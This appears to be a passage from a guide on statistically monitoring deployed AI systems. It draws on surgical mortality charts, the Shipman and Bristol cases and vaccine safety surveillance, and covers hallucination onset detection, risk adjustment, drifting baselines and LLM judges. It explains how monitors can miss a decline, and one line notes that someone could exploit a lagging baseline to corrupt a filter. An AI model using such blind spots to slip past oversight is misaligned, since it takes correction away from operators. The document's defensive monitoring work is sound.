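The study used 2,700 test answers, 943 of which contained at least one passage that human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Each token had 33 measurements, including the probabilities the language model had assigned to its words. Itkin used these to estimate the information per token at D = 3.5. With one false alarm every 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a theoretical minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

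The real detectors were much slower. The best one used a CUSUM but replaced the log-likelihood ratio with the output of a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
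| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets. Delays measured only on caught onsets understate how slow a detector is, because one that reacts only to obvious cases can look fast. When Itkin counted the delay for each missed onset as running to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate of one every 100 tokens is also too high for most uses. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so there would be roughly one false alarm in every answer without a hallucination.

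The nonlinear score produced about two-thirds of the improvement over the linear detector, and adding up evidence over time contributed less. The learned score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of information per token, which by itself makes detection 4.5 times slower than the minimum. The observed delay was about twice what that rate predicts, because the formula describes long runs, while the detector, when it succeeds, reacts within about a dozen tokens. Neighbouring scores are strongly correlated, but the standard correction for this predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, roughly ten times too long. The minimum is also optimistic because it assumes independent tokens, and another estimate of D gives a minimum of 1.6 tokens. The results cover only the first hallucination in each answer, and all the answers come from one collection.

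Recalibrating the score can't shorten the delay, because multiplying every score by a constant changes the threshold in the same proportion. Itkin also tried adding a measure of how much five new answers to the same prompt contradicted the original answer. This added information, but the retrained detector was no faster.

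## How can a worse system be told apart from a harder workload?

A surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them, even if the surgery is as good as ever. In the same way, a spam filter makes more mistakes when more of the mail is hard to judge. An ordinary CUSUM on the death rate or error rate raises an alarm in both cases. Risk adjustment deals with this by comparing each result with a prediction for that patient or message. It works well when the predictions are right, but bad predictions can hide a real decline.

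### Scoring two patients

The standard method comes from Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one UK centre from 1992 to 1998, after which 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. From the first two years, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, they estimated each patient's risk of death, p. The only predictor they needed was the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other facts that doctors know before they operate:

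ln[p/(1 − p)] = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

The paper's slope of 0.77 is a misprint. *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2011) gives the correct figure.

The chart tests whether every patient's odds of death, p/(1 − p), are now R times as high as predicted. The log-likelihood ratio for one patient is

ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp) if the patient dies
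−ln(1 − p + Rp) if the patient survives

Steiner and colleagues chose R = 2, which makes the last term ln(1 + p).

| | Low-risk patient | High-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Parsonnet score | 0 | 50 |
| Predicted risk of death, p | 2.5% | 54% |
| Score for a death | 0.69 − 0.02 = +0.67 | 0.69 − 0.43 = +0.26 |
| Score for a survival | −0.024 | −0.43 |

After one low-risk patient dies, about 28 similar patients have to survive before the sum returns to its previous value. For high-risk patients, a single survival more than offsets a death.

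These scores go into an ordinary CUSUM that resets at zero. With a threshold of 4.5, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years of work at that centre. It detects a doubling of the odds of death after 215 patients on average, compared with 485 for a simpler chart that adds up observed minus expected deaths.

An unadjusted CUSUM signalled in March 1995 that the centre's trainee surgeons, whose death rate was only 2.5%, were better than their peers. Another had signalled at the end of 1994 that one experienced surgeon was worse. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because trainees got the easy cases. If a trainee's operation went badly, a senior surgeon took over, and the hospital then counted the patient as the senior surgeon's. An AI filter that passes its hardest items to human reviewers gets the same advantage, and its error rate will change whenever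 the operator changes the rule for passing them on.

### The same calculation for a filter

For a filter, the counterpart of the Parsonnet score is a prediction of each message's difficulty, based on features such as language, length and attachments. A model trained on past labelled decisions uses these features to estimate p, the chance that the filter will get the message wrong. The sum of p over a day's sample is the expected number of errors, and reviewers count the observed number. If the filter has a 2% error rate and reviewers label 200 messages a day, an operator would need about 36 days of data to collect 143 errors, the number of deaths in Steiner and colleagues' model.

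Suppose that 90% of messages are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 11%. The overall error rate is 2%. If the hard share rises to 15%, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, although the filter is as good as before. The unadjusted CUSUM with a false-alarm interval of 500 days would raise an alarm after about 27 days. The table shows how a risk-adjusted chart with R = 1.25 responds to five errors on each of two days.

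| | Usual mix | Harder mix |
|---|---|---|
| Easy messages | 180 | 170 |
| Hard messages | 20 | 30 |
| Expected errors | 4 | 5 |
| Observed errors | 5 | 5 |
| Day's adjusted score | +0.12 | −0.12 |

An easier workload can also hide a decline. If the share of hard messages falls to 5%, the expected error rate is 1.5%. If the filter's error rate then rises by a third on both kinds of message, the overall rate would return to 2%, and an unadjusted chart would show no change.

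It is safer to adjust for difficulty using features that the filter can't influence. Steiner and colleagues note that the Parsonnet score leaves out the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries because surgeons judge that themselves and could exaggerate it, knowingly or not, until they always appeared to beat the prediction. The filter's own confidence has the same weakness. If the filter got worse and became less confident, it would raise its own expected error rate, and the adjusted chart could stay flat.

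Users lose just as many legitimate messages when the mail gets harder as when the filter gets worse, but the adjusted chart stays flat if only the mail has changed. An operator should therefore keep the unadjusted chart as well.

### When would the alarm have come at Bristol, and for Shipman?

Two British scandals let statisticians test these methods on failures that had gone on for years. One was the high death rate among babies after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The other was the murder of more than 200 patients by Harold Shipman, their general practitioner (GP).

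Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) analysed both scandals in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*. Their test adds up log-likelihood ratios much as a CUSUM does, but it does not reset at zero. Woodall prefers the CUSUM for this reason in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001) applied simple Shewhart charts to the same scandals.

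| Data | Method and threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol, patients under 1 year old, 1984–95 | Spiegelhalter and colleagues: sequential test, boundaries they considered reasonable | After publication of the 1991 national surgical register |
| Bristol and 11 other hospitals, in three periods | Mohammed and colleagues: three standard deviations | Third period, 1991 to March 1995 |
| Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, 1979–97 | Spiegelhalter and colleagues: sequential test for doubled odds of death | 1985 or 1997 |
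| Shipman's female patients aged 65 and over, 1992–98 | Mohammed and colleagues: three standard deviations | 1993, then 1995–98 |

Mohammed and colleagues say that control charts could have provided a basis for action in 1987, but Bristol stayed within the limits on their own charts until the third period. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in September 1988, noticed a problem before then. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry heard that he was worried at an early stage about how long the operations took.

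For Shipman, the alarm date varies by twelve years depending on the source of the data and on which doctors he is compared with, a far bigger difference than any between charts in earlier sections. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that even the earliest possible alarm would have come just before he killed his 65th victim, in January 1986. That alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs.

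### One murderer among 1,009 doctors

The Shipman Inquiry wanted to know whether such a chart could work for every GP. Paul Aylin and three colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. In the usual account, the chart flagged twelve doctors, including Shipman, and nearby care homes explained the alarms for the other eleven.

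The original paper, *Following Shipman* (2003), reports 33 doctors in its abstract, including Shipman. They crossed a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, with an estimated 97% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. According to *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005), the twelve come from a stricter setting, for a rise of four standard deviations. Both numbers are right. Thomas, in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, describes the stricter setting as a death rate four times higher than expected, which is not the same as a rise of four standard deviations.

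The care homes are a likely but unproven explanation. *Following Shipman* says that poor data, nursing homes and hospices probably account for most of the additional alarms. A statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into deaths at an English hospital, says that the eleven doctors worked in areas with more care homes than average. But the explanation depends on how many care-home residents each doctor had as patients, which no routine database recorded.

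Billett and colleagues investigated five of the eleven doctors. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients' death rates were 45% to 139% above the county average. The rates correlated strongly (0.95) with the share of deaths that occurred in nursing homes, but that correlation rests on only five doctors. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. However, both reviewers knew which doctors they were investigating, and the notes for 39 of the patients had too little detail for either reviewer to say that they would have signed the death certificate.

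Billett and colleagues also warn against accepting the explanation too easily, because a high death rate in nursing homes might itself be a sign of poor care. An operator could make the same mistake with a filter that often wrongly blocks messages in one dialect. If the difficulty model learns to rate those messages as "hard", the adjusted chart will include the extra errors in its baseline and won't show the bias.

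The alarms also create a lot of work. Spiegelhalter and Best put the number of GPs in England and Wales at 27,000 or more, and at the same rates the two thresholds would flag about 320 and 880 of them over seven years. The researchers had already widened their limits to allow for unmeasured differences between patients, because death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs even after adjustment for age. An operator who runs a separate chart for each language or customer should likewise expect many alarms, most of them caused by the workload. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend treating each alarm as a reason to look further, which is also how drug regulators treat a safety signal.

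### When the risk model goes out of date

Risk models drift too. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated deaths across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%.

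A chart based on the 2011 predictions would be almost useless, because a surgical team could become much worse and still look better than expected. If every patient had a predicted risk of 7.6%, a CUSUM with R = 2 would subtract ln(1.076) = 0.073 for each patient and add 0.693 for each death. Its sum would tend to rise only if more than 10.6% of patients died, nearly four times the actual rate.

Steiner and colleagues guard against this with a second CUSUM for improvements. When it signals, the hospital should re-estimate the risks, because predictions that are too high make the main chart less sensitive. More generally, Woodall recommends monitoring the risk model itself. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) presents a CUSUM that checks whether a classifier's predicted probabilities still match the outcomes. In simulations with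 accurate predictions, the CUSUM gave false alarms at the intended rate of 0.5% per time point.

If a filter makes more errors than its difficulty model predicts, the operator can't tell from the numbers alone whether the filter has become worse or the difficulty model is outdated. The operator can investigate by running a stored copy of last year's filter on today's mail, whereas a hospital can't repeat an operation on the same patient. One set of labels is enough to score both versions. If only the new version makes more errors than before, an update probably caused the decline. If both do, the mail or the rules have probably changed. This method fails when the operator rents the filter and the provider has withdrawn the old version.

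### Frozen and moving baselines

Outdated risk models are usually updated. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of QRISK, a British model that its developers now refit every year. Updating makes sense for predicting a patient's risk, but in monitoring it also builds any decline that has already happened into the model's predictions.

In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, Jan Poloniecki and others proposed a chart that compares the most recent patients, enough of them for 16 expected deaths, with all the earlier ones. The baseline therefore grows with every operation, and Steiner and colleagues object that small, gradual changes may escape detection.

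The filter whose error rate climbs by half a percentage point every 800 days reaches 2.9% after four years, 0.9 points above a frozen baseline of 2%. A baseline that averages the previous 90 days always lags by about 45 days, so the gap between it and the current rate stays at 0.03 points however long the rise lasts. Even if chance errors in the baseline did no harm, a CUSUM designed for a half-point rise would signal about every 375 days with this baseline, instead of every 500. Staff who investigated one of these alarms would find almost no difference from the previous quarter and would probably call the alarm false. Someone who wanted to corrupt the filter could exploit this.

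A real example is the heart-transplant programme at St George's Hospital in London, which the hospital suspended in 2000 after a run of deaths. In *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) applied seven tests to all 371 transplants, 79 of which were followed by the patient's death within 30 days. A CUSUM with a fixed benchmark of 15% signalled too many deaths at operation 57, in 1990. Poloniecki's own chart, with its internal baseline, first had enough data at operation 104, and it signalled a fall in deaths. Because 12 of the first 30 patients had died, almost any later death rate looked like an improvement.

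The fixed benchmark was also disputable. The researchers had no agreed national figure and used 15%, while the estimates they found ranged from 9% to 12.3%. They still recommended the chart with the internal baseline, because a hospital can run it with only its own records. That chart is good at showing recent changes, but it can't show that a programme has been poor from the start.

An operator can run both kinds of chart on the same labels with almost no extra work. A sudden fault should set off both. A slow decline will eventually set off the frozen chart but not the moving one, and so will a fault that is older than the moving window.

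The frozen chart also keeps signalling when the work gets harder for a legitimate reason. Suppose a platform adopts new rules that are harder to apply, and even a well-run filter now gets 2.5% of decisions wrong. The chart will then signal about every 27 days, or 13 times a year, until staff learn to ignore it. At that point the operator has to set a new baseline. Estimating the new error rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 24,400 labels, or 122 days at 200 a day, and any decline in the filter during those days becomes part of the new baseline.

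The operator should change the frozen baseline only after an investigation, and record the date and reason. Keeping the original baseline and limiting the total change from it also helps. Otherwise, ten reasonable revisions of 0.1 percentage points each would let the error rate rise from 2% to 3% without anyone having decided that 3% was acceptable.

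## What can AI monitoring take from drug and vaccine safety?

Drug regulators have decades of experience with false alarms. AI operators can learn from these regulators how to check an alarm before acting on it and how to measure the bias in a monitoring system. The statistical tests are harder to apply to AI, because they assume that the product stays the same and that someone records who received it.

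Regulators call an alarm a safety signal. It is a statistical excess that calls for investigation but does not by itself prove harm. Regulators look for signals in voluntary reports and in health records. In the United States, anyone can file a voluntary report about a vaccine with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020) notes that doctors and patients are encouraged to report important events even if they aren't sure the vaccine caused them.

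### Screening voluntary reports

Voluntary reports can't show how common a reaction is. Many cases go unreported, and *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* points out that the reports lack an accurate count of the people exposed. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing the mix of reports for one product with the mix for all the others. The numbers below are invented.

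| | Seizures | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other vaccines | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of seizures among the new vaccine's reports by their share among the other reports:

(20/400) / (100/10,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

This vaccine would meet a common rule for flagging products, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a standard test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation.

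The ratio can also change while the risk stays the same. If news coverage prompts 600 more people to report sore arms after the new vaccine, seizures become 20 of 1,000 reports and the ratio falls to 2. A product that raised the rate of every kind of harm by the same factor would have a ratio of 1, however dangerous it was.

Analysts use several related measures of disproportionate reporting, including the reporting odds ratio and the information component. *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines* notes that the reporting odds ratio misses fewer real signals than the information component but gives more false ones. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS data, counted a signal only when four measures agreed. This removes some false signals, but all four measures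 use the same reports, so a burst of publicity can distort them all.

Many drug safety signals never get a proper follow-up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* searched for later research on 56 suspected reactions flagged from voluntary reports and found no study confirming any of them.

### Comparing observed and expected events

In active surveillance, researchers count events in the health records of a known population. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with several healthcare organisations in 1990, covers about 10 million people, or 3% of the US population. Since 2005 its researchers have monitored new vaccines with weekly data. They choose a few possible harms and a risk period, such as the 42 days after vaccination, then compare the number of events observed, c, with the number expected if the vaccine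 added no risk, μ.

If the vaccine multiplies the risk by r, the log-likelihood ratio is

(1 − r)μ + c·ln r

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) explains that the Datalink's first tests fixed r in advance, which could lead to contradictory conclusions. If researchers expect 100 events and observe 120, a test for a 20% increase scores +1.9, which favours a higher risk, but a test for a doubling scores −16.8, which strongly favours no increase.

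The maximised sequential probability ratio test avoids this by using the value of r that best fits the data, which is c/μ. When c is above μ, the evidence is

μ − c + c·ln(c/μ)

and otherwise it is zero. With 20 events observed and 10 expected, this comes to 10 − 20 + 20 × 0.693 = 3.86.

Whether 3.86 is enough depends on how long the researchers plan to monitor, because a false signal is more likely to arise by chance over a longer period. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated exact critical values that keep the chance of a false signal at 5% over the whole period.

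| Monitoring ends when the expected count reaches | Critical value | Critical value if a signal needs at least four events |
|---|---|---|
| 20 events | 3.63 | 3.18 |
| 100 events | 3.95 | 3.64 |

The result is a signal in every case except the longer period without a minimum number of events.

Without a minimum, a single early event can trigger a signal. With the 20-event limit, one event is enough if it happens when fewer than about 0.01 events were expected. Ruling out such signals leaves more of the 5% allowance for later, so the critical value can be lower then. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, requiring six events instead of one raises the chance of detection from 92% to 95% and shortens the average time to a signal from 6.96 expected events to 6.57. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of four events for general use.

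### The Vaccine Safety Datalink's record

RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, became available in the US in late 1998. It sometimes caused intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself and can become blocked. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) describes how 15 voluntary reports led to a suspension within a year. A national study then found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. Yen and colleagues put the excess at one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine left the market.

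Researchers later ran sequential tests on the Datalink's past records to see when the tests would have signalled a problem. Davis, Kolczak and colleagues (2005), in *Active surveillance of vaccine safety*, found a signal after 2,589 doses. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, used the maximised test and found a signal in week 16, in May 1999. Both signals would have come at about the same time as the voluntary reports.

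Even that timing may be optimistic. At one excess case per 10,000 infants, 2,589 doses would cause about a quarter of a case on average, so the first replay probably depended on very few early cases. The replays also used complete records. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Datalink studies now wait 12 weeks for late records to arrive. With that delay, the May signal would have come in August, after the voluntary reports had raised concern.

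The Datalink did better with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) describes a signal based on about 43,000 doses given between February 2006 and August 2007. The combined vaccine roughly doubled the risk of a seizure caused by fever 7 to 10 days after vaccination, compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection.

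A follow-up study compared 43,353 children who had the combined vaccine with 314,599 who had the two injections. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (2008) reports nine seizures per 10,000 children in the combined-vaccine group and four per 10,000 in the other. At those rates, the combined-vaccine group had about 39 seizures, compared with 17 expected at the lower rate. The committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine on 27 February 2008, six months after the end of the period covered by the data behind the signal. Klein and colleagues later studied twice as many doses and estimated one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

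*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports ten signals in three years of monitoring five vaccines. The seizure signal led to a change in policy, and the other nine were false. The researchers monitored five to seven outcomes per vaccine, or 25 to 35 in all. If each had a 5% chance of a false signal, chance alone would have produced only one or two. Other causes of the false signals included inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups.

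The absence of a signal can also mislead. In 2005, VAERS received reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary, after a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink found no cases, which Davis says reassured federal agencies. But Lieu and colleagues' figures show that only 0.18 cases were expected after 119,972 doses. Even if the vaccine had made the syndrome ten times as common, the Datalink would still have had a 17% chance of finding none. An AI operator who reports "no signal" should also state how large a problem would have to be for the monitoring to detect it.

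### From a signal to a decision

Regulators separate detecting a signal from deciding what to do about it. The table shows each step for the seizure signal, with a suggested equivalent for an answer engine.

| Step | Combined vaccine | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | More seizures than past rates predicted | More reported faults than past rates predicted |
| Validation | Staff checked medical records | Reviewers check the answers and remove duplicate reports |
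| Causal study | Researchers compared children who had the combined vaccine with those who had two injections | Engineers put the same questions to the old and new versions |
| Action | The committee withdrew its preference | The operator restores the old version, restricts the new one or warns users |

Validation removes most false signals with little effort. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot in which researchers reviewed about 500 statistical signals from UK medical records and closed more than 400 during validation. For the combined vaccine, staff read 451 records of possible seizures and confirmed that 87% were seizures with fever.

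The causal study has to account for differences between the groups. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends a large cohort study after a rapid signal, because the rapid analysis usually has too little data to adjust for these differences. But only six of the 18 rapid vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed included a thorough follow-up.

The response to a confirmed harm also depends on the benefits and the alternatives. When the committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine, it noted that the separate injections were available and the combined vaccine was in short supply. Later rotavirus vaccines also cause some intussusception but stayed in use. Yen and colleagues cite US estimates that they prevent 53,444 hospital stays for every 35 to 166 they cause. An AI operator might similarly keep an update that introduces a few faults if it fixes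 many more.

An operator can still act before the study is finished. Restoring the previous version of an answer engine usually does much less harm than suspending a vaccine, so the operator can reasonably restore it on weaker evidence and investigate afterwards.

### Measuring the monitor's own bias

A negative control is an outcome that the product can't plausibly cause. If a monitoring system keeps finding increases in such outcomes, the system is at fault. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) chose 93 negative controls for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. They analysed nine months of health records, month by month, and counted how many controls produced a signal. With a sound method, about 5% of them should.

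| Method | Compared with earlier rates in other people | Compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Maximised test | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Correction for bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the first comparison, correcting for bias helped more than correcting for repeated testing. In *Bayesian safety surveillance with adaptive bias correction*, Bu, Schuemie and colleagues applied the maximised test to six US databases and found a false-signal rate of about 27%, when the intended rate was also 5%.

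The bias correction treats the error in a new result as another draw from the errors seen in the controls. Suppose b is the logarithm of the estimated risk ratio and s is its standard error. If the controls' errors have an average of m and a standard deviation of v, the corrected test statistic is

(b − m) / √(s² + v²)

For example, a risk ratio of 1.5 with a standard error (s) of 0.2 gives an uncorrected statistic of 0.405/0.2 = 2.0 and a one-sided p-value of 2%. If m and v are both 0.2, the statistic falls to 0.7 and the p-value rises to 23%. A larger sample would shrink s but not v.

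The correction also makes real harms harder to detect, and it assumes that the new outcome has the same kind of bias as the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption a leap of faith, but a smaller one than assuming no bias.

Comparing people with themselves worked better because their age, health and habits mostly stay the same. But the comparison can still mislead if something else changes over time. Davis describes an early analysis in which an old whooping-cough vaccine wrongly appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. Health plans had probably become better at recording seizures by the time the new vaccine arrived. Similarly, a more prominent "report a problem" button could make an updated answer engine look worse than the old one.

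### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gandhi and colleagues found no rapid-cycle studies of products other than vaccines. Vaccines are easier to monitor than drugs because vaccination happens on a known date, most of the harms under study follow soon afterwards, and millions of healthy people receive the same product. People take drugs for different lengths of time and already have the illnesses the drugs treat. The maximised test can still work for drugs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on old records that found the known harms of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two negative controls. An AI summariser that someone reads every morning for years is more like a long-term drug than a vaccine.

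An AI system also changes while people are using it. The maximised test compares totals since monitoring began, so a long good record can delay detection of a later rise in faults. Suppose an answer engine has had 100 faults, exactly as many as expected, when its fault rate doubles. With a limit of 200 expected faults and a minimum of four, the critical value is 3.80. The test reaches that value after a further 33 expected faults, compared with about 10 if the rate had been double from the start.

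For slow drift, a CUSUM that runs across versions is a better choice than starting a new test with each version, as regulators do with each new vaccine. With separate tests, each version would add another 5% chance of a false signal, and a version that lasts only a few weeks may never produce enough faults to test.

Records of exposure are another problem. A clinic records the vaccine and the date, but someone who reads an AI summary in a forwarded message may not know that a machine wrote it, let alone which version. Suppose a new version doubles the fault rate, but half the answers recorded under its name came from the old one. Its fault rate would then appear only 1.5 times as high. In Kulldorff and Silva's calculations with a limit of 100 expected events and a minimum of three, the average time to a signal rises from 8.9 expected events to 28.5 when the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

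A more serious difficulty is that people can't report harm they don't notice. Parents notice a child's seizure, but readers of a slanted summary don't see what it left out. Those who do complain may be objecting to an accurate answer. Disproportionality analysis can't correct for unreported harm because it only compares the reports people file.

AI monitoring may also lack an unexposed group. If every user gets an update on the same day, the operator can compare them only with earlier users, as in the more biased of Schuemie and colleagues' two designs. Keeping a random group on the old version solves only part of the problem, because people who never use the new version may still hear its errors from friends. The difference between the groups would then understate the harm.

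AI operators have a large advantage in that they can test two versions on the same items, such as the current filter and the stored copy of last year's, and can create positive controls, which are known faults that a monitor ought to find. For example, an operator can mix 50 deliberately faulty answers into the reviewers' work and count how many the reviewers catch. Positive controls are scarce for vaccines because few harms are well established and doctors try to prevent the ones that are.

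### What this would look like for an answer engine

An answer engine could keep four kinds of record.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Fault reports | The user's description of the fault, with the version, topic, language and sources filled in automatically |
| Exposure counts | The number of answers shown each week, by version, topic and language |
| Comparison groups | A random 2% of users who keep the old version for eight weeks, and a set of questions put to both versions |
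| Negative controls | Reports of faults that the update could not have caused |

For example, suppose an update changes how the engine chooses news sources. Under the old version, users reported a misleading source in 2 of every 100,000 answers about elections. The new version gives 500,000 such answers, so the operator expects 10 reports but receives 20. The evidence is 3.86, which counts as a signal when the planned limit is 100 expected reports and the minimum is four.

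But reports of arithmetic mistakes and other unrelated faults have also risen by half over the same weeks, because the operator made the report button larger. If reports about sources would have risen by the same proportion anyway, the expected number is 15 and the evidence falls to 0.75, which is no longer a signal. In practice the operator would need dozens of such controls, because any one of them can rise by chance. Many reports about a single widely shared answer should also count as one event, because the test assumes that events are independent.

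Several businesses that rent the same model could combine their results without sharing users' conversations. In the Datalink, a central team sends the same program to every healthcare organisation, which runs it behind its own firewall and returns only weekly counts. Davis advises limiting these files to five to ten variables, because researchers always want more detail and each addition makes the weekly work slower and more expensive. Whether AI companies share results this way may depend on legal reporting duties, which a later section covers.

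To detect slant, reviewers would have to read a random sample of summaries alongside the original articles, without knowing which version wrote each summary. If the share of summaries that leave out a main opposing view rose from 4% to 6%, reviewers would need about 1,900 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Using the same articles for both versions would probably reduce that number, because some articles are harder to summarise fairly than others.

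## What can be monitored when correct answers are late, missing or scored by another model?

Few operators can pay people to read thousands of summaries after every update, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Operators therefore monitor the system's inputs, its outputs, or scores from a second AI model, all of which they can measure immediately. Each of these can stay stable while the system gets worse. A small, steady supply of human labels corrects much of this problem. Outsiders without labels can still check cheaply whether a model has changed.

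### Watching inputs and outputs

As earlier sections explained, monitoring only the inputs misses concept drift and often raises alarms over harmless changes. Some methods fill in the missing labels from the system's own confidence, so they would miss a filter that became confidently wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the false-alarm guarantees of these methods depend on how well that confidence matches the system's actual accuracy, which is hard to check.

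Outputs can be just as misleading. Suppose the filter makes 400 mistakes in 20,000 decisions, blocking 200 legitimate messages and letting through 200 spam messages. If both kinds of mistake rise to 250, the error rate goes from 2% to 2.5%, but the number of blocked messages stays the same.

An operator might monitor whether generated answers are coherent and consistent. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested such measures on 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Coherence, which measures how free successive steps are of contradictions, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. These measures can miss errors because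 a model can reason consistently from a wrong stock figure.

### Letting a language model judge

A language model that scores another model's answers measures quality more directly, but it makes mistakes of its own. Let e be the filter's true error rate, s the share of errors that the judge flags, and f the share of correct decisions that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports an error rate of

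e·s + (1 − e)·f

If the judge catches 90% of the filter's errors and wrongly flags 5% of its correct decisions, a true error rate of 2% is reported as 6.7%, and a true rate of 2.5% as 7.1%. The reported rates are too high, but they still show the rise. However, if an update to the judge lowers the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags from 5% to 4.5% at the same time, the reported rate is 6.6%, and the filter appears to have improved.

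An operator who has estimated s and f from human labels can reverse the formula:

e = (reported rate − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for this bias, with confidence intervals, and shows that a sufficiently accurate judge can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. A poor judge makes the corrected figure unstable. If s − f is only 0.2, a chance error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of five points in the estimate.

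The correction may also fail when an operator compares two versions of a system. If the judge misses more of the new version's errors, it will score that version too high, even if the operator measured s and f carefully on the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one set of calibration labels between models without a good reason, and warns that a modest remaining bias can reverse the result of a close comparison.

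### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

Zhang and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require the operator to know s or f. The judge scores all the traffic, and people label a small random sample of it. The estimated error rate is

human rate on the sample + η × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

where η sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people find 4 errors in 200 decisions, or 2%. The judge flags 7.5% of the same 200 decisions but only 6.7% of the other traffic. The sample was probably a little harder than usual, so the true rate is probably a little below 2%. With η = 0.26, the estimate is 1.8%.

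The judge's average bias cancels because it affects both of the judge's rates equally, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the operator chooses η from earlier data. A bad η can still make the estimate noisier than one from the human labels alone. For the judge above, η = 1 would give 2.5 times the variance, because false flags greatly outnumber real errors.

A mediocre judge saves little time when errors are rare. With the best η, about 0.26, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions makes the 200 human labels as informative as roughly 260 would be alone. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.5%, they would be as informative as about 650. By the earlier formulas for detection delay, the time needed to detect a rise to 2.5% would fall from 27 days to about 22 with the first judge and 11 with the second.

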